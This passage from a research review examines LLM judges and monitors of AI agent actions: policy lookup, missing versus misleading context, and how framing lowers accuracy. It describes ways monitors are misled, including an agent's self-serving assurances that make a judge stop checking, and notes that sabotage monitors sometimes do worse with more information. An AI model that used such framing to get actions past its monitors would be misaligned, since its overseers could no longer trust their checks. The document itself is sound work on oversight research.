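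Zhao and colleagues had no condition without rules, so they can't say how well a model would judge safety from its training alone. They also didn't reverse a rule, which would have shown whether the models follow rules that conflict with their usual judgements. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they changed GPT-4o's definition of "unsafe" to leave out the agent's intention.

### Judges that look up their own rules

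A firm with hundreds of rules may not want to put them all into every prompt. In *RePolicy* (2026), the judge sees the full record of an agent's run and a short description of what each policy covers. It picks a policy, reads the full text, and then gives a verdict. *RePolicy* scores the choice of policy and the verdict separately, so it can distinguish a judge that never read the relevant rule from one that read it and misapplied it. The first kind of error involves both missing information and weak judgement, since the judge lacks the rule because it chose the wrong policy to read.

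*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a similar system, which navigates an editable tree of policies before giving a verdict. It chose the right place in the tree 93.1% of the time and gave the right verdict in 93.7% of 7,033 cases. These two figures alone don't show that the policies produced the correct verdicts, because a judge can choose the wrong policy and still give the right verdict by default, or choose the right policy and then not use it.

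*ConsisGuard* (2026) makes much the same point about judges that reason: a final label doesn't show whether the model applied the policy correctly. Its judge must write a rationale based on the policy before it rules, and an auditor can check that rationale. *AdaGuard* (2026), which studies another judge with user-defined policies, acknowledges that tracing the judge's gains to particular parts of its training would take further controlled tests.

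Li and colleagues tested several judges on PolicyGuardBench, which labels whether the recorded runs of web agents break a given policy. LPG and DynaGuard-4B, both designed to read an operator's rules, had F1 scores of 77.9% and 77.0%. GuardReasoner-8B, which Li and colleagues class as a judge with fixed categories, scored 77.6%. GPT-4o, an older general model with no special training for the task, scored 87.8%. These judges differ in size and training as well as in how they treat rules, so the ranking can't show how much any of them gained from reading the policy. Removing the broken rule from the same records, as Li and colleagues did on DynaBench, would measure that gain directly.

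## Does a stronger judge make up for missing information, and can extra context hurt?

A stronger judge can make up for a missing fact if it can infer the fact, knows it from training or can look it up. Otherwise it has to guess like any other judge. Extra context can make verdicts worse, and sometimes a single misleading line is enough. Most of the experiments below test judges that grade answers and summaries, so the effects may differ in size for judges of agent actions.

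### Strengthening the judge without changing the view

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as judges on 2,000 pairs of responses, each with the source text. The judge had to pick the better response using criteria in a fixed order of priority: whether it was right to answer or decline, then whether it stuck to the source, then completeness, then conciseness. A pick counted as correct only if the judge chose the better response in both orders of presentation, so random choice would score 25%.

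Larger models mostly did better:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 29.7% | 43.4% |
| SFRJudge (8B and 70B) | 39.3% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o (mini and full) | 38.8% | 45.8% |

Every judge saw the same source text, so these gains must come from the judges themselves. Other ways of adding computation helped little. A majority vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten samples from one judge was hardly better than taking a single sample.

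The best model, OpenAI's o1 (long since replaced by newer models), scored only 55.3% when given the source. It was right on 96% of the pairs where one response wrongly declined to answer, but on only 48% of those where declining was correct. On conciseness in question answering it scored 15%, well below chance. Xu and colleagues suspect it preferred longer responses, which would make many of the conciseness errors failures to use the information it had. Scores changed little when the prompt named the one criterion that mattered, so unclear priorities explain few of the errors.

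The judges' accuracy somewhat overstates how well they judged, because some correct picks were based on the wrong criterion. GPT-4o read the explanations behind six judges' correct picks, and accuracy fell by about 20 points when only picks made on the right criterion counted. Xu and colleagues also never tested the judges without the source text, so we can't tell from their results how much it helped.

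### Strengthening a judge that lacks the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, did remove the source, and compared three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. In one case, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that was given only this reply found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

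On the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty items they flag and the share of sound items they pass) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Accuracy varied by only about two points between judges in either condition, but was about twenty points higher with the source. On another benchmark, RAGTruth, the strongest judge had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. Both scores are low, so many errors remained even with the source that better judgement could fix.

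More rounds of judging couldn't replace the missing material either. In one test, a model revised its answers after reading a judge's complaints, and a program checked how many of the user's constraints the answers met. When the judge couldn't see the task, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round lowered it again. A model that was simply told to revise reached 87%. The share fell nearly as much when the judge saw the request without the constraints, which is more likely in practice than hiding the whole task.

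These results come from a company, Hosho. Kumar and colleagues tested 81 predictions that they had written down in advance. Of these, 50 were right about the direction of the effect, but only 32 met the numerical threshold. The measured gaps are more trustworthy than the theory built on them.

### When information and strength help each other

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) tested how well models monitor AI agents when they see either the agents' actions alone or the actions and the agents' written reasoning. The monitors performed better with a larger budget for their own reasoning, and this improvement was steeper when they could read the agents' reasoning.

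A steeper curve means that information and judgement interact, as in the backup example. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions soon runs out of evidence to reason about. Adding the agent's reasoning reduces the minimum achievable error, but the monitor has to interpret a long text to benefit.

By contrast, the spread between Kumar and colleagues' judges on LLM-AggreFact was about the same with and without the source. The results may differ because the added material is harder to use in some tasks than in others. Comparing a claim with a passage that contradicts it takes little skill. A small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another found slightly more errors in such text than the language-model judge did (93% against 92%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. However, it failed on summaries, which reword their sources.

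### A weak judge with the answer, a strong judge without it

Context can also make up for a judge's lack of skill. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour each, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six language models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models judged the same responses with no reference answer, with an answer they had written themselves, or with the expert's answer.

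The table shows agreement with the experts on single responses, split by whether the judge could answer the question itself. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could it answer? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
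| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Each judge failed on different questions, so figures are comparable only within a row. On questions they couldn't answer, the judges agreed with the experts little more than by chance, but they agreed more once they saw the expert's answer. Krumdick and colleagues report that the small Qwen model with expert answers could judge the same responses better than GPT-4o without them.

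The missing item was a solution, not a fact about the case, so this result doesn't show that information matters more than a judge's strength. A finance professional could work out the solution from the question, so the errors without it were mostly failures of capability. The equivalent for an action judge would be a note on which folder a script deletes, when the judge can already see the script. Such a note lets a firm use a cheaper judge, but someone has to write it, and it has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers supplied with the existing benchmark were wrong or badly reasoned.

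They also tested wrong and irrelevant references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, 0.69 with the expert's reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. The unrelated reference, which acts as a placebo, did not lower agreement. The wrong one did, because the judges largely followed it, as their instructions required.

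### Will scale be enough?

The optimistic case is that many errors that seem to come from missing information really come from weak inference, and will disappear as models improve. When today's judges all fail with the information they are given, a better one may still find a clue in it that they missed. Stronger models have also learned more of the rules that people normally expect an agent to follow, so a prompt can leave those rules out. And a judge with good judgement should detect when a deciding fact is missing, and request it or look it up.

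The pessimistic case is that no amount of reasoning recovers a fact that the view doesn't determine. Kumar and colleagues base this on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $Z$ be the deciding fact, $V$ the view, $K$ what the judge knows from training, and $D$ its verdict. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Because the judge rules on $V$ and $K$ alone,

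$$I(Z;D)\ \le\ I(Z;V)+I(Z;K\mid V)$$

A verdict can't contain more information about a fact than there is in what the judge is shown and what it already knows combined. A larger model can know more, which is why it may do better on a question about well-known software. But when a coin toss decides the fact, a model of any size has no prior knowledge of the result.

Both arguments are sound, and in practice they differ only in whether the judge may gather evidence. The inequality holds for a fixed view. If the judge can run a query and see the result $E$, the limit rises by $I(Z;E\mid V,K)$, and a stronger judge may be better at choosing which query to run.

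In the backup example, a perfect judge errs on about 30% of requests when it can't see the backup line and 3% when it can. Suppose two judges both start without the line but can look it up, and both rule perfectly on whatever they have seen. A judge that checks a random half of the requests has an error rate of about 16%, and one that checks 90% has an error rate of about 6%. The second judge's rate is far below 30%, the lowest rate possible for a judge that never sees the line.

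Giving judges tools seems to work so far, as when Shi and colleagues let them open an agent's files and slides. But a judge with tools still has to notice reliably when information is missing, and a model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at that. Firms also have reasons to forbid lookups, since each one takes time and brings in text that an attacker could have written. A lookup also can't help if nobody recorded the fact. For example, only the user may know whether they wanted a folder deleted, and then the judge must ask them.

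Greater knowledge can also lead a judge to disregard the facts it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers that judges were supposed to grade against, and found that the judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they already knew. An action judge with strong expectations about a common backup program could make the same mistake when a firm has configured the program unusually.

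### Length or relevance?

Long inputs might make a judge less accurate because they are long, or because they contain something distracting or misleading. Comparing short cases with long ones isn't enough to separate these causes. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as source texts and responses got longer, but the kinds of question also differed in length. The pairs on which o1 scored 96% had source texts averaging 1,444 tokens (pieces of words), while the pairs on which it scored 48% averaged 418. The longest responses were the needlessly long ones in the conciseness tests, and those tests were hard for another reason.

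Kumar and colleagues varied length and relevance more directly. When they hid the true source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors that judges found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more damage, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It was as long as the source, so its content is the more likely cause. A judge that mistakes a document for the source would report every mismatch with it as an error.

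Short irrelevant additions seem mostly harmless. The irrelevant explanations in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* had little effect on most judges, whether judging requests or replies. Because those explanations were brief, this result does not rule out harm from a log of many thousands of words. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that current monitors often do better with less information.

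In Kumar and colleagues' tests, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the detection rate they had with all of it. An action judge could benefit in the same way from a short excerpt of the backup log. But a person or another model has to select the excerpt, and if the line about excluded folders is left out, a case that depended on good judgement becomes one of missing information.

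Adding context that looks useful can also undo most of the benefit of the source. When a judge assessed news summaries, seeing the article raised its precision, which is the share of its complaints that were justified. Adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain. An article can have many good summaries, and the judge may have treated differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

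### One line that made judges stop looking

Added context can make judgements worse even when it is short. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. Shah and colleagues had removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement, so the judges had to infer it.

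In a second condition, the judge also saw one line from a record of replacements. The record was incomplete, and for 24 replaced documents, the line wrongly listed the document as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents alone | Documents and the record's line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
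| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The evidence in the documents was the same in both columns, and all four judges had shown they could use at least some of it. When the line appeared, they mostly passed the answer without comment. Many of these misses are use failures under this report's definitions.

In the judges' defence, nobody had told them that the record was incomplete, and an official record is normally better evidence than two similar abstracts. The theorem that extra facts can't hurt assumes that the judge knows how reliable each source is, and these judges didn't. When Shah and colleagues added a warning about missing entries, or labelled the line as an unverified note, the three larger commercial models recovered most of their lost catches. Claude's recovery could be due to chance, and Gemma regained at most 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

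But the line also worsened the judges' results when it correctly read "no replacement recorded". When the judges recovered, they again raised false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. All the older documents they wrongly flagged had titles nearly identical to the newer document's, which suggests that some of their successes without the record came from matching titles. With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every fault, but a simple lookup program would have done the same.

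An action judge faces the same risk from a status line such as "no backup failures recorded". If the backup program never tried to copy the folder, the line is true but may still keep the judge from reading the configuration file below it.

### When the added text argues for a verdict

An agent's own account of its work combines facts with an argument for approval. Anthropic's auto mode removes this account from what the judge sees, partly for that reason. Yet the agent's reasoning helped OpenAI's monitors, so the better choice probably depends on whether the agent reveals more than it conceals.

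No experiment described here isolates the agent's framing from the facts that come with it, but two results come close to doing so. Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and Gao in which language models that audited code missed more problems after reading false assurances from an analysis tool, and instructions in the prompt didn't reliably restore their performance. An agent that writes "I have checked that this folder is backed up" offers the same kind of assurance. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues kept 1,520 responses identical and told judges what their verdicts would mean for the model under evaluation. This systematically distorted the assessments. The framing came from the prompt rather than from an agent, but it had no bearing on the responses' quality, so the result shows that framing can change a verdict without adding any relevant fact.

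An experimenter could test the effect of an agent's framing directly by giving the judge the same true facts as a neutral list, as the agent's case for the action, and as a case against it. Differences between the verdicts would measure the effect of framing alone.

### What a null result means

Suppose an experimenter adds a fact to the view and the judge's error rate stays the same. It is tempting to conclude that the judge already had enough information, but several other explanations fit:

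| Why the error rate might not change | How to check |
|---|---|
| The fact was already in the view, or the judge had inferred it | Search the original view, and ask the judge for the fact |
| The judge can't interpret or apply the fact | State it plainly in a short case, and try a stronger judge |
| A habit or a cautious instruction decides the verdict anyway | Change the instruction or the names of the verdicts |
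| The added text does as much harm as the fact does good | Add a placebo of the same length |
| The judge catches more unsafe actions but blocks more safe ones | Report the two error rates separately |
| The experiment is too small | Report the range of effects that the data allow |

Extra context can help and hurt a judge at the same time, and both effects are easy to overlook when they cancel out. In a hypothetical case, a judge errs on 20% of deletions whether or not it sees the backup log, but on 28% when it sees an unrelated log of the same length. Having to read a log therefore raises the error rate by 8 points, and the backup log's content lowers it by 8. An experimenter who didn't test the unrelated log as a placebo would discard a useful fact, when a one-line summary might have conveyed it without the added errors.

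Small experiments also produce uninformative null results. If the added fact corrects 10 verdicts out of 200 and makes 10 correct ones wrong, the measured effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 percentage points either way. The data would be compatible with a 4-point improvement, which could matter a great deal to a firm that reviews thousands of actions a day.

A well-measured finding of no improvement shows that this material, in this form, won't much improve this judge on this mix of cases. That may be all a firm needs to know to decide against adding it. The finding is evidence that the missing fact wasn't causing the errors only if the judge can state and apply the fact, a placebo does no harm, and neither error rate changes. Even then, a different missing fact could be causing the remaining errors.
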